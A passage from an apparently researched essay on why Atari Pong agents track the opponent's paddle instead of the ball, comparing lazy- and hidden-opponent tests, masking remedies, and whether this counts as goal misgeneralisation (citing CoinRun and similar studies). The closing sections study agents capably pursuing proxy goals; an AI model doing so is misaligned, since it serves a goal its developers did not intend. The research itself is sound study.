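A second study supports this. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, mainly investigated agents that see a masked image, but they also tested DQN and C51 agents from the same collection, this time with sticky actions switched off. They trained their own PPO agents with sticky actions and switched them off only for the test. Their results and those of the 17-game study differ greatly:

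| Agent | Ordinary, sticky off | Ordinary, sticky on | Lazy, sticky off | Lazy, sticky on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | 19 | 3 | −15 |
| C51 | 21 | 5 | 18 | −13 |
| PPO | 21 | 18 | −4 | −15 |

C51 seems to have learned a routine that depends on exact timing. Against the original opponent, it plays almost perfectly without sticky actions but scores 16 points lower with them. Without sticky actions, it also beats the lazy opponent easily, which would be surprising if it relied heavily on the opponent's paddle. C51 may usually win the point with its first or second shot, which would give the lazy opponent little chance to disturb the rally.

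Unlike with C51, sticky actions lower DQN's score by only 2 points in ordinary Pong, so DQN must be responding to what is on the screen rather than repeating a fixed routine. The lazy opponent still lowers its score by 18 points without sticky actions and by 34 with them. PPO shows the same pattern, although the comparison is less direct because the two studies trained separate PPO agents, for 40 million and 200 million frames. Memorised rallies are therefore a reasonable explanation for C51's results, but they don't explain the other agents' results well.

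The reason sticky actions make the lazy opponent so much more damaging is less obvious. The serve may be part of it. If the opponent stands still during serves, an agent that depends on the opponent's paddle may lose several points in a row after conceding one. Without sticky actions, a strong agent seldom concedes that first point. Sticky actions also push the agent's paddle off course, and the agent must then line up with the ball again while the opponent's paddle indicates the wrong height.

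The usual figure of −15 depends on the randomness of the test as well as on what the agent has learned. Without sticky actions, DQN wins slightly more than half the points against the lazy opponent. In the toy model, this requires a $w$ below about 0.18. An agent that only lined up with the frozen paddle would win far fewer points.

These comparisons have weaknesses. The masking study lists 40 million training frames for all its agents, but the collection's training runs lasted 200 million, so the two studies may have used different snapshots of the same runs. Turning off sticky actions also makes games repeat. One kind of masked agent scored 20 against the lazy opponent with a confidence interval from 20 to 20, which suggests that its thirty games were nearly identical and that their average may reflect only a few distinct rallies.

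### Easy for people, unfamiliar to a network

In the 17-game study, Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent whose score falls in a simplified game must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons. This assumes that a change which is easy for people is also small for the network, and their own results contradict it. In Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields one pixel to the right, which they say people often don't notice. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, and to 475 when the shields moved three pixels. In River Raid, in which the player flies a jet along a river, they changed only the colours, and PPO's score fell from an expert-level 16,186 to 368. Pressing buttons at random scored 1,476 in the recoloured game.

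Depending on exact colours or pixel positions can reasonably be called a shortcut, but this broader use of the word makes the conclusion much weaker. Every failure in an altered game would then count as evidence of a shortcut, and we could no longer conclude from the drop in Pong that the opponent's paddle was the cue.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way of describing what is unfamiliar about a game position. They sort states by how an agent could get into them:

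- On-policy states are those the agent meets by following its own policy from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are those it could reach by playing differently.
- Unreachable states are valid positions in the game that no way of playing would produce from the usual start.

Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, so they could change its state directly. In one example, they filled in a single line segment before play began. This brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its total reward was about a tenth of what it was without the change. They had not searched for a change that would defeat the agent, and the filled segment is not an obvious substitute for anything else the agent needed to track. The unfamiliar-positions explanation would predict the same kind of failure in Pong.

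In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is practically never 60 pixels away from the ball while the ball is travelling right, towards the agent. That distance is quite common when the ball is travelling left, because steep shots leave the opponent behind. The network was therefore trained on frames with the paddle and ball far apart, but hardly ever with the ball moving right, and it can detect that difference only by comparing successive frames. This novelty is subtler than a change of colour, but the results from Space Invaders and Amidar suggest that subtle novelty can be enough to lower an agent's score.

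DQN still wins ordinary Pong 21–2 with sticky actions, even though the repeated actions keep putting its paddle in places it did not choose. This is evidence against general fragility. However, these are off-policy states at most, and DQN probably met many of them in training. Playing well in them doesn't guarantee that it would play well in unreachable states.

### How much altered rallies contribute

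The lazy opponent may reach the ball late and hit it with a different part of its paddle, which changes the angle of the return. The agent can also face a different mix of serves and long rallies. These situations don't need to be difficult to lower the agent's score, as long as they differ from what it practised.

The masking study weakly suggests that these effects are real. Agents that saw a mask of the objects won every game 21–0 with the opponent hidden, but their average scores fell to between 8 and 20 against the lazy opponent. They evidently didn't need to see the opponent's paddle, so altered rallies could explain the drop of 1 to 13 points.

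Another reading is possible, because a network may respond differently to a missing cue than to a false one. It might give the opponent's paddle some weight when the paddle is visible and rely on the ball when it isn't. It would then do well against the hidden opponent but still follow the frozen paddle part of the way. An ordinary pixel agent could also lose points for either reason, but its losses are mostly much larger than 13, so altered rallies are unlikely to be the main cause.

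### The evidence for each kind of agent

The evidence that an agent follows the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball is strongest for the SCoBots, because their decision tree compares the two paddles and their scores collapse when the opponent disappears. The published path through the tree covers only one moment of play, but anyone with the tree can check the other paths.

For neural networks that receive a list of object positions, the evidence comes from scores. In the masking study, Blüml and colleagues report that an agent that had won every ordinary game 21–0 scored −21 against the lazy opponent and −20.9 against the hidden one. Hiding the opponent leaves a gap in the list, which makes that result ambiguous, but the lazy opponent leaves no gap. Losing every point is also roughly what one would expect of an agent that lines up with a frozen paddle and misses serve after serve.

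DQN and PPO agents that learn from the screen fail against both the hidden and the lazy opponent, but sticky actions barely affect them in ordinary Pong. Substantial use of the opponent's paddle explains all of these results, while each rival explanation accounts for only some of them. How much the agents rely on the paddle is uncertain, but DQN narrowly beats the lazy opponent without sticky actions, which suggests that the reliance is well short of complete.

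Hiding the opponent also lowers these agents' scores further than making it lazy does, to around −20 compared with −15. Unfamiliarity may account for the difference, but the stand-in explanation could too, because hiding the paddle removes even the rough guide to flat shots that a frozen paddle provides.

C51's score of 18 without sticky actions is evidence against heavy reliance on the opponent's paddle. It is premature to call its drop from 5 to −13 an example of that shortcut, because C51 was already playing badly in conditions it hadn't trained for.

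### Measurements that would decide

The explanations differ most clearly in where the agent puts its paddle, and an emulator can record this at every step. Let $p$ be the height of the middle of the agent's paddle when the ball reaches its side. A researcher could play many games against the lazy opponent and fit the equation

$$p = w\,e + (1-w)\,b + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that allows for the offset in how the script lines up its paddle. A large $w$ would support the stand-in explanation. If neither height predicted $p$ well, the network would be responding erratically. A $w$ near zero, with misses mainly on steep or fast balls, would point to altered rallies.

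The separate influences of $b$ and $e$ have to be estimated in the altered game. In random play, the two heights have a correlation of 0.996, which makes the uncertainty in an estimate of either one's influence about eleven times larger than if they were uncorrelated. Once the opponent freezes, the heights no longer move together, and a modest number of games should be enough.

In a more decisive experiment, a researcher could save the game just after the opponent has hit the ball, then play out the same flight many times with the opponent's paddle held at a different height each time. The opponent can't affect the ball during that flight, so the ball takes the same path in every run. Any difference in where the agent goes must come from the opponent's paddle, apart from the chance effects of sticky actions, which the researcher could switch off or average out.

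Moving the opponent's paddle by only 3 or 4 pixels would be especially informative, because the paddle normally strays about that far from the ball and such images are common in training. If the agent uses the paddle as a stand-in for the ball, its own position should shift slightly in the same direction. If the score falls because the images are unfamiliar, small displacements should have no effect and only large ones should cause trouble. A good player might also adjust its position to aim away from the opponent, but it would always keep its paddle within reach of the ball.

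A researcher could test for memorised play with a method that Witty and colleagues call agent swaps. One agent plays the first part of a rally against the ordinary opponent, and then the agent under test takes over. The opponent's paddle still tracks the ball, but the agent under test would not have produced this rally itself. An agent that depends on memorised play should do badly, while one that follows either the ball or the paddle should carry on normally.

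Witty and colleagues also compare the reward a network predicts from a given state with the reward the agent then collects. DQN already makes such predictions. If it kept predicting a won point while its paddle waited near the frozen opponent's height and the ball went past, it would be treating that position as a good one. Random confusion is less likely to produce the same error repeatedly.

Dillies and colleagues published an example in which a PPO agent moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. This comes close to measuring position, but it covers a single moment, and a confused network might also have moved down. Repeating the saved-position experiment over a few hundred flights would give an estimate of $w$. C51 would be a good agent to include alongside DQN, because its scores suggest that it relies much less on the paddle.

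## Why do agents learn the shortcut, and what removes it?

In ordinary Pong, an agent earns almost the same reward whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, so something other than the reward must lead agents to follow the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues suspect the cause is visual, because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle doesn't. The paddle is also much larger. Software usually shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 pixels for agents that learn from pixels, which leaves the paddle about six pixels tall and the ball one or two.

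Flicker is probably the smaller problem, because most pixel agents receive four frames at once and a ball missing from one will often appear in another. The ball's small size is harder to overcome. Neuwirth and Riley's best agent was the one they trained with an enlarged ball. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) also suggests that networks struggle with the ball. It examines a different kind of agent, which learns a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The study took the world models of five agents whose Pong scores roughly matched published results and let a separate PPO policy play inside each model. The models handled the ball so poorly that the study concentrated on it. An agent can evidently win at Pong while part of its network represents the ball badly, although this doesn't show that these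 agents used the opponent's paddle instead.

The ball's size and flicker explain less about SCoBots and other object-centric agents, which show the shortcut most clearly. These agents receive the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle as numbers from the console's memory, which should hold the ball's position even in a frame that doesn't show the ball. They still lose nearly every point when the opponent is hidden.

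### Easy to extract or reliable

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied both properties in artificial classification tasks with two features and measured shortcut bias, which is how far a network over-relies on the more available but less predictive feature. They describe the tendency to learn shortcuts as a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear networks.

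In Pong, the ball's height is slightly more predictive, and the opponent's paddle is probably more available on the screen. Hermann and colleagues say that both properties matter. Blüml and colleagues, who apply the theory in their study of masked images, overstate it when they summarise it as saying that agents rely on the simplest feature to decode and not on the most discriminative one. With a correlation of 0.996 in random play, the paddle is almost as predictive as the ball, so even a modest advantage in availability could lead an agent to rely on the paddle.

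Availability matters partly because networks learn available features sooner. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The network learns features fastest when they line up with the kernel's strongest directions.

A simple linear model, offered here only as an illustration, shows how this could work in Pong. The model predicts where the ball will arrive from the opponent's height $e$ and the ball's height $b$, which appear in its input with strengths $A$ and $B$:

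$$\text{prediction} = uAe + vBb$$

The weights $u$ and $v$ start at zero, and training changes them in small steps to reduce the squared error. As long as $e$ and $b$ are nearly equal, each step changes $u$ in proportion to $A$ and $v$ in proportion to $B$. Multiplying by the input strengths again gives contributions in the ratio $A^2$ to $B^2$, so once the prediction is roughly right, the paddle's share of it is

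$$w = \frac{A^2}{A^2+B^2}$$

If the paddle's signal is twice as strong as the ball's, $w$ is 0.8. If it is only half as strong, $w$ is still 0.2. In the earlier toy model of partial reliance, an agent with $w = 0.2$ returns only about 45% of balls against a lazy opponent.

The linear model does eventually correct itself, because the ball is the more accurate input, but it can learn this only from moments when the two heights differ. Writing $\sigma_d^2$ for the variance of that difference and $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of the ball's height, the speed of the correction relative to the initial learning is

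$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{A^2B^2}{(A^2+B^2)^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.996, the first factor is about 0.008, and the second is never more than a quarter, so the correction is at least 500 times slower than the initial learning. It should be slower still in Pong itself, where an error of a few pixels usually doesn't lose a point. This would help explain why long training on the ordinary game doesn't remove the shortcut.

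The model works less well for an agent that receives a list of positions. If the two heights have equal strength in the list, $w$ should start at 0.5 and the agent should still return some of the lazy opponent's shots. But in the masking study, such an agent lost every point. Something about lists must make agents rely more on the paddle, and it can't be availability in the sense of size or contrast.

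### Taking the opponent out of the input

The most direct remedy is to withhold the opponent's position from the agent. Before training, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the SCoBots' object list, along with details Pong doesn't require, such as colours. These guided agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots given the full list, and they could still play when the opponent was hidden. Training was also faster, taking 5 hours 42 minutes instead of 7 hours 41 minutes, probably because the software had fewer relations to calculate.

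A guided agent's success with a hidden opponent was guaranteed, because the agent receives the same input whether or not the opponent is visible, and a hidden opponent plays as usual. The score of 17.5 is more informative because it shows that an agent can win comfortably without knowing where the opponent is. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agent only has to return steep shots, which the opponent struggles to reach. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for an agent that learned from recordings with part of the information masked. That agent did about as well as the recorded player, which had used the full screen.

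The lazy opponent is a better test of a guided agent. The agent can't follow a paddle that is missing from its input, so any drop in its score would have to come from the altered rallies. That drop would also give a rough estimate of how much altered rallies lower other agents' scores.

However, a person must already know what to delete. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues knew because they had read the decision tree and then studied the opponent's movements. Deleting the wrong information can lower an agent's score, as their results in Boxing suggest. Guided agents averaged 69.0 there, against 97.1 for unguided ones. The deleted information included the boxers' previous positions, which an agent needs to tell how they are moving.

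### Rewarding closeness to the ball

Delfosse and colleagues also tried leaving the opponent in the input and adding a reward for keeping the agent's paddle level with the ball. They describe this reward as inversely proportional to the distance between the paddle and the ball, but the printed formula is the vertical distance itself. That would reward the agent for staying away from the ball, so the formula presumably lacks a minus sign or some other conversion.

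The extra reward was mainly meant to give beginners rewards more often. With it, a new agent hit a winning shot about once every 820 steps, while a random player hit one about every 2,230. Delfosse and colleagues add that agents trained this way don't rely on the opponent to master the game, but report no scores to support this.

The extra reward for staying close to the ball could plausibly remove the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle. Ordinary Pong rewards an agent for hitting the ball, however inexactly, while the extra reward depends on the exact distance to the ball at every step. But an agent that follows the opponent's paddle also stays close to the ball most of the time, typically within about 4 pixels by the earlier estimate, so it would collect most of the extra reward. Scores against the lazy and the hidden opponent would show whether the reliance disappears.

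This remedy requires less knowledge from the designer than deleting the opponent does, because someone who has never heard of the shortcut could still guess that a Pong player should stay near the ball. However, extra rewards can create new problems. Rewarding the agent for being as close as possible to the ball favours hitting it with the middle of the paddle, while most winning shots come from the ends. In Skiing, another Atari game, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

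### Showing the agent only the objects

A third remedy keeps the opponent visible but simplifies the picture around it. Blüml and colleagues call their version OCCAM, short for Object-Centric Attention via Masking. Software finds a rectangle around each object and removes everything outside the rectangles. They compared four kinds of mask:

- Object masks keep each object's original appearance on a black background.
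- Binary masks replace every object with a plain white rectangle.
- Class masks give the rectangles a different shade for each type of object.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate binary image, so that the ball and the opponent's paddle never share one.

They trained agents with PPO on ordinary Pong for 40 million frames, using three seeds for each kind of input, and included raw pixels and a list of positions for comparison. The scores below are interquartile means over ten games per seed, with 95% intervals in brackets and sticky actions switched off:

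| Input | Ordinary opponent | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 21 | −4.4 (−11 to 0) | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 (20 to 20) | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 (−2 to 20) | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 (3 to 14) | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 (−1 to 20) | 21 |
| Position list | 21 | −21 (−21 to −21) | −20.9 (−21 to −21) |

All the agents look equally good in the ordinary game. Against the lazy opponent, their scores range from almost perfect to the worst possible, although they had the same learning algorithm and amount of training. An agent's input clearly has a large effect on whether it depends on the opponent's paddle.

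The differences among the masks are much less certain. Before rounding, all these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which is consistent with averaging the middle 16 of 30 pooled games. An interval from −2 to 20 is very wide for 30 games and suggests that the agents with binary masks won some games easily and lost others. With sticky actions off, an agent tends to repeat the same game, so this split may largely be a difference between three trained networks, and a fourth network could fall on either side.

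Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with sticky actions switched on. A shorter paper on the same idea, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gives another set of scores, with standard deviations instead of intervals:

| Input | Lazy opponent, sticky actions on | Lazy opponent, shorter paper |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −7.1 (−10 to −4) | −10.2 ± 5.1 |
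| Object masks | 12.1 (10 to 15) | 8.6 ± 6.5 |
| Binary masks | 11.6 (5 to 16) | 7.2 ± 10.9 |
| Class masks | 2.6 (−4 to 9) | not tested |
| Planes | 16.9 (16 to 18) | not tested |
| Position list | −19.3 (−21 to −16) | −17.6 ± 2.9 |

In all three sets, agents with masks win on average, agents with raw pixels lose, and agents with a position list lose almost every point. But once the games vary, object masks fall from 20 to 12.1 and planes move into first place. The narrow interval for object masks in the first table therefore made them look much more consistent than they were.

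In the repeat, switching on sticky actions lowered the scores of two ordinary pixel agents against the lazy opponent, DQN's from 3.4 to −3.9 and PPO's from −4.4 to −7.1. Both scored −15 in the 17-game study, so sticky actions explain less than half of the gap between the two studies. Different training runs or a different treatment of serves might explain the rest. C51's score fell much further, from 18 to 1.3, as one would still expect if it had memorised a routine.

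### Untroubled by a hidden opponent, hurt by a frozen one

With most kinds of masks, agents played as well as usual when the opponent was hidden but lost many points when it was frozen. This could be because freezing the opponent alters the rallies, or because the network uses the paddle only when it is visible. A third possible explanation is that the network adds the two cues together. This is less likely, because removing the paddle would then usually shift the agent's aim too, and some of the hidden games should have gone badly.

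Training agents on masks that omit the opponent would help separate the two remaining explanations. If their scores also dropped to about 11 against the lazy opponent, altered rallies would be enough to explain the result. If their scores stayed near 21, the agents in the study must have been following the frozen paddle at least part of the time. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who tested only the hidden opponent would have concluded that all four masks solved the problem completely.

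### Why masks might help, and what they cost

Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of the masks and the type of network. Their image-based agents use a convolutional network, which processes a picture in small patches of neighbouring pixels. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, so the two are often close together, and the network can easily relate them. A list of positions doesn't have this spatial layout, which might explain why agents that receive one do so badly.

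This doesn't explain why masks beat raw pixels, because the raw-pixel agents use a convolutional network too. Pong also has little background to remove. Perhaps the masks make the ball more available, by showing it as a bright shape on black or filling in its rectangle when the ball flickers. Researchers could test this by brightening or enlarging the ball in the raw image and changing nothing else. If availability is the reason, agents trained on those images should also do better against the lazy opponent.

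Masks don't have this benefit in every game. When the cars stop in Freeway, agents with object masks or binary masks score 0, while raw-pixel agents score about 7. In River Raid, the masks remove the river and leave only the objects on it. Agents with masks still score about 8,000 in the ordinary game, probably because they memorize the river's course, but they drop below 3,000 when the river becomes a straight channel. Raw-pixel agents score about 6,700 there, so masks may remove seemingly irrelevant background that an agent needs when the game changes.

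Training takes two to four hours per agent for raw pixels and most masks, but six to ten hours for planes, because every type of object adds another image. Class masks and planes also require software that can tell the types apart.

*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, concentrates on planes, now called object channels. It reports that they make agents substantially more robust to altered Atari games, and that adding them to the raw pixels works better than pixels alone. The combination might avoid the problem in River Raid, since the river would still be visible to the agent. But it also restores the original picture and any shortcuts that picture allows, so a gain averaged over many games doesn't guarantee a gain against the lazy opponent.

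### Varying the opponent during training

The remedies so far change the agent's input or reward but not the game. Another approach is to change the opponent during training so that its paddle no longer reveals the ball's position. PPO can learn to beat a lazy opponent if it trains against one, so it should also be able to learn to beat a mixture of ordinary and altered opponents.

The linear model suggests that a small share of altered games in the mixture is enough. If the opponent is lazy in one game out of ten, and its height in those games is unrelated to the ball's, the variance of the difference between the two heights rises from 0.8% to about 21% of the variance of the ball's height. This makes the correction towards the ball roughly 26 times faster. Following the opponent's paddle would also make the agent lose points, which it hardly does in the ordinary game.

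In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues recommend varying a game's rules and appearance in this way and note that their software makes this possible with few resources. They trained their agents only on unmodified games, so they didn't test the idea. Such variation may slow learning. Neuwirth and Riley's agents learned much more slowly against an opponent that wandered while the ball was flying away from it than against one that always tracked the ball.

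Training on varied opponents also weakens the lazy opponent as a test. An agent that has practised against the lazy opponent might learn to check whether the other paddle is moving, follow it if it is, and look for the ball only if it isn't. This agent would beat the lazy opponent but still fail against one that moves in parallel with the agent. Researchers would therefore need to reserve at least one kind of opponent for testing.

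One advantage of varied training over deleting information is that a designer can vary many parts of the game at once without knowing which of them the agent would otherwise exploit. But it removes the shortcut only if at least one variation breaks the link between the position of the opponent's paddle and that of the ball, so varying only the colours would leave the shortcut intact.

### Are symbols needed?

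The Darmstadt papers differ on whether an agent needs a symbolic representation, such as a list of named objects, to avoid the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues write that the success of masks contradicts the SCoBots paper's claim that solving the problem in Pong requires symbols. Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-wrote both papers, so the group is partly revising its own position.

The unguided agents in the SCoBots paper had symbols and still failed when the opponent was hidden, so the symbols did not stop them from learning the shortcut. The symbols did help people find the shortcut in a decision tree and delete the opponent with a single change. Dillies and colleagues say directly that reasoning over symbols does not break up a correlation like the one between the paddle and the ball.

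The masking study doesn't show that symbols are harmful, because the agents given a position list differ from those given masks in network type and number of frames received, as well as in the form of their input. The masks also depend on object-detection software, so they use some of the same knowledge as a list. Giving the same positions to several types of network would be a fairer test of whether the list itself is harmful.

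Dillies and colleagues propose learning cause and effect in the game instead. Their program, COMET, compares the console's memory with the objects on the screen and searches for short equations that predict how each value changes. A language model then labels the values. COMET correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds from one game of Pong played by a person, which lasted about 8,000 steps.

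COMET also made a mistake much like the agents'. It explained the opponent's paddle movement by the ball's vertical speed, because the two match most of the time and the equation is simpler than the true rule, which compares the positions of the paddle and the ball. Dillies and colleagues suggest deliberately changing the ball's speed and checking whether this directly changes the paddle's movement. They had tried such changes by hand but had not built them into COMET, and they didn't train an agent on the resulting model. Still, the result suggests that a preference for simple rules can lead to the shortcut even without a neural network or a flickering picture.

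A more recent method repairs an agent's rules after it has failed. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stores the agent's knowledge as explicit rules that a program can execute. Between rounds of play, a language model reads records of what happened and proposes a small edit. A separate program accepts the edit only if performance improves on the cases it targets and doesn't get worse on a protected set. If the success rate stays the same, the edit can still pass if it improves a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of wasted actions. On a set of text-based household tasks, three rounds of edits added 13 rules and raised the success rate from 0 to 100%.

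The JAXtari paper names Kintsugi as a way to repair shortcuts, but Cao and colleagues tested it on text-based tasks and robot manipulation, not on Pong. In Pong, the method would need test games in which the shortcut fails. Suppose the agent's rule is to line up with the opponent's paddle, and the language model proposes lining up with the ball instead. In ordinary games the two rules win about equally often, so the checking program might not detect an improvement that would justify accepting the edit. The improvement would be obvious if the test cases included some lazy games, but someone would first have to think of freezing the opponent.

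## Is failing against a lazy opponent a case of misalignment?

The Darmstadt researchers think it is. The SCoBots paper, by Delfosse and colleagues, describes Pong as a case of "goal misalignment", in which an agent optimises a side-goal that matches the target goal in training but not in a later test. The HackAtari paper, also by Delfosse and colleagues, treats shortcut learning in reinforcement learning and "goal misgeneralisation" as two names for the same thing.

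Blüml and colleagues consider an agent misaligned if it has failed to "learn to select actions for the right reasons". On this view, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle is already misaligned while it is winning 21–2, and the lazy opponent only exposes the problem.

Elsewhere, "misalignment" usually refers to goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, reserves "misaligned" for a model that acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. It is much less clear whether a Pong agent has such a goal than whether it uses a shortcut.

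### When skill survives but serves another goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) divides failures in new situations into two kinds. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. The paper considers the second kind more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skill to bring about very bad outcomes.

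Their formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded series of moves, $\tau$. Either an agent pursuing some reward produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that isn't directed at any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tried this on simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A path leading straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random away from a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in their games they judged the agents by watching them play.

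Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could learn to do the task well with only a little extra tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. They also look for a non-trivial task at which the agent scores almost perfectly in the new situation, which justifies attributing a goal to it. The network need not represent that goal internally or "desire" it.

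A newer formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), keeps the central requirement that the agent be robustly capable with respect to the wrong goal, so that its failure is not just a lack of capability.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a figure starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

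The success rate alone would not have revealed this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

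Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different learning algorithm and also made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had evidently been hitting coins by accident.

In a normal level, an agent trying to reach the wall behaves the same as one trying to move right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out which goal the agent was pursuing. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

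### Pong under the two definitions

By the Darmstadt definition, an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle is misaligned, whatever its score. The narrower definition is harder to apply to Pong. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin still shows skill by getting through an unfamiliar level alive. A Pong agent that loses 6–21 has its paddle in the wrong place most of the time, and the score doesn't show whether the agent put it there precisely or let it drift, so the loss looks like a failure of skill.

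The case for calling this failure misalignment would be stronger if someone showed that the agent competently lines up its paddle with the opponent's. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner, although it was rewarded only for its own visits. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than random play. In both games, the other player's position reliably showed the agent where to go in training but not in the test.

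When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a generalisation failure but not as goal misgeneralisation. The lazy opponent could be causing either kind of failure in Pong agents.

Even an agent that clearly follows the opponent's paddle might not count as a case of misalignment. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task, and matching the height of a motionless paddle is about as simple as a Pong task can be.

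Partial reliance is another difficulty, although Shah and colleagues allow for mixed goals. One of their agents trained in short games where monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was useful. In longer games, it kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had gone, though it still collected some apples, which earned the reward. An agent that divides its effort between shields and apples gets some of each, but a Pong paddle placed between two heights can miss both.

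DQN's reliance seems to be only partial, so DQN is a weak candidate for goal misgeneralisation. The agent with a position list is a better candidate because it loses every point, as an agent competently pursuing the wrong target would.

It is also unclear whether the agent follows the opponent's paddle as a goal or only as a poor way of locating the ball. In the second case, it would still be trying to score. Ordinary play gives some support to this reading, because an agent that wins 21–2 must have learned where to place its paddle to score, not just how to stay level with the opponent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) says that goal misgeneralisation emphasises shortcut reward functions over shortcut policies, and Pong looks more like a shortcut policy. But the definitions by Langosco and by Shah are based on what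 an agent appears to pursue, so they can't easily separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief about where the ball is.

### The observation that would settle it

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how to score such a case. They trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese usually lay in one corner, then moved the cheese. They measured how well the agents reached the cheese and how well they reached the corner, which was the proxy goal. A low score for the cheese with a high score for the corner indicates goal misgeneralisation, while low scores for both suggest a loss of skill.

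The equivalent in Pong is to count how often the agent's paddle ends up within 8 pixels of the frozen opponent's height, after correcting for the usual offset. The paddle-height recordings proposed earlier would provide this count. Only balls that arrive far from the frozen paddle should count, because otherwise an agent that follows the ball would also score well. A paddle placed at random would be within that range roughly one time in ten. If the agent's paddle were within range nine times in ten, its behaviour would fit Langosco and colleagues' definition. If it were within range only one or two times in ten, the agent would have failed at both tasks.

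A researcher could check the extra condition set by Shah and colleagues with a short training run, letting an agent from ordinary Pong practise against the lazy opponent and measuring how quickly it recovers. If it needed only a small fraction of the 10 million frames on which new PPO agents learned that game, it would count as capable of the intended task.

Another test, based on CoinRun's invisible coin, would be to hide the ball and leave the opponent visible. An agent that kept returning the ball without seeing it would have to be using the opponent's paddle. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a screen without a ball is unfamiliar and most agents probably use the ball to some extent.

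### The case for the broader word

The best defence of the Darmstadt usage is that the agents in CoinRun and Pong fail for the same reason. In both games the reward is correct, but two rules earn almost the same amount of it in training, and the agent learns the one its designers didn't intend. How skilful the agent looks afterwards depends partly on the game, because a CoinRun agent has many chances to show that it can still jump and dodge, while a Pong agent can only move a paddle up and down.

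Shah and colleagues also apply their term loosely. In an appendix, they describe an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and they interpret this as a misgeneralised goal of detecting rulers. If a program that makes a single decision about each picture can have such a goal, it seems arbitrary to say that a Pong agent can't.

This defence works for Pong, where researchers can name the unintended rule. It works less well for some other failures that Blüml and colleagues call misalignment. In the recoloured River Raid, for example, it's hard to name anything that PPO was still doing well. If "misaligned" covers such failures too, it means little more than "brittle". Many readers know the word from discussions of AI systems that pursue their own ends, and they will take it to mean more than these experiments support. "Shortcut"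 describes the evidence from Pong accurately, while "goal misgeneralisation" would first require recording where the paddles go.

### What failing and passing leave open

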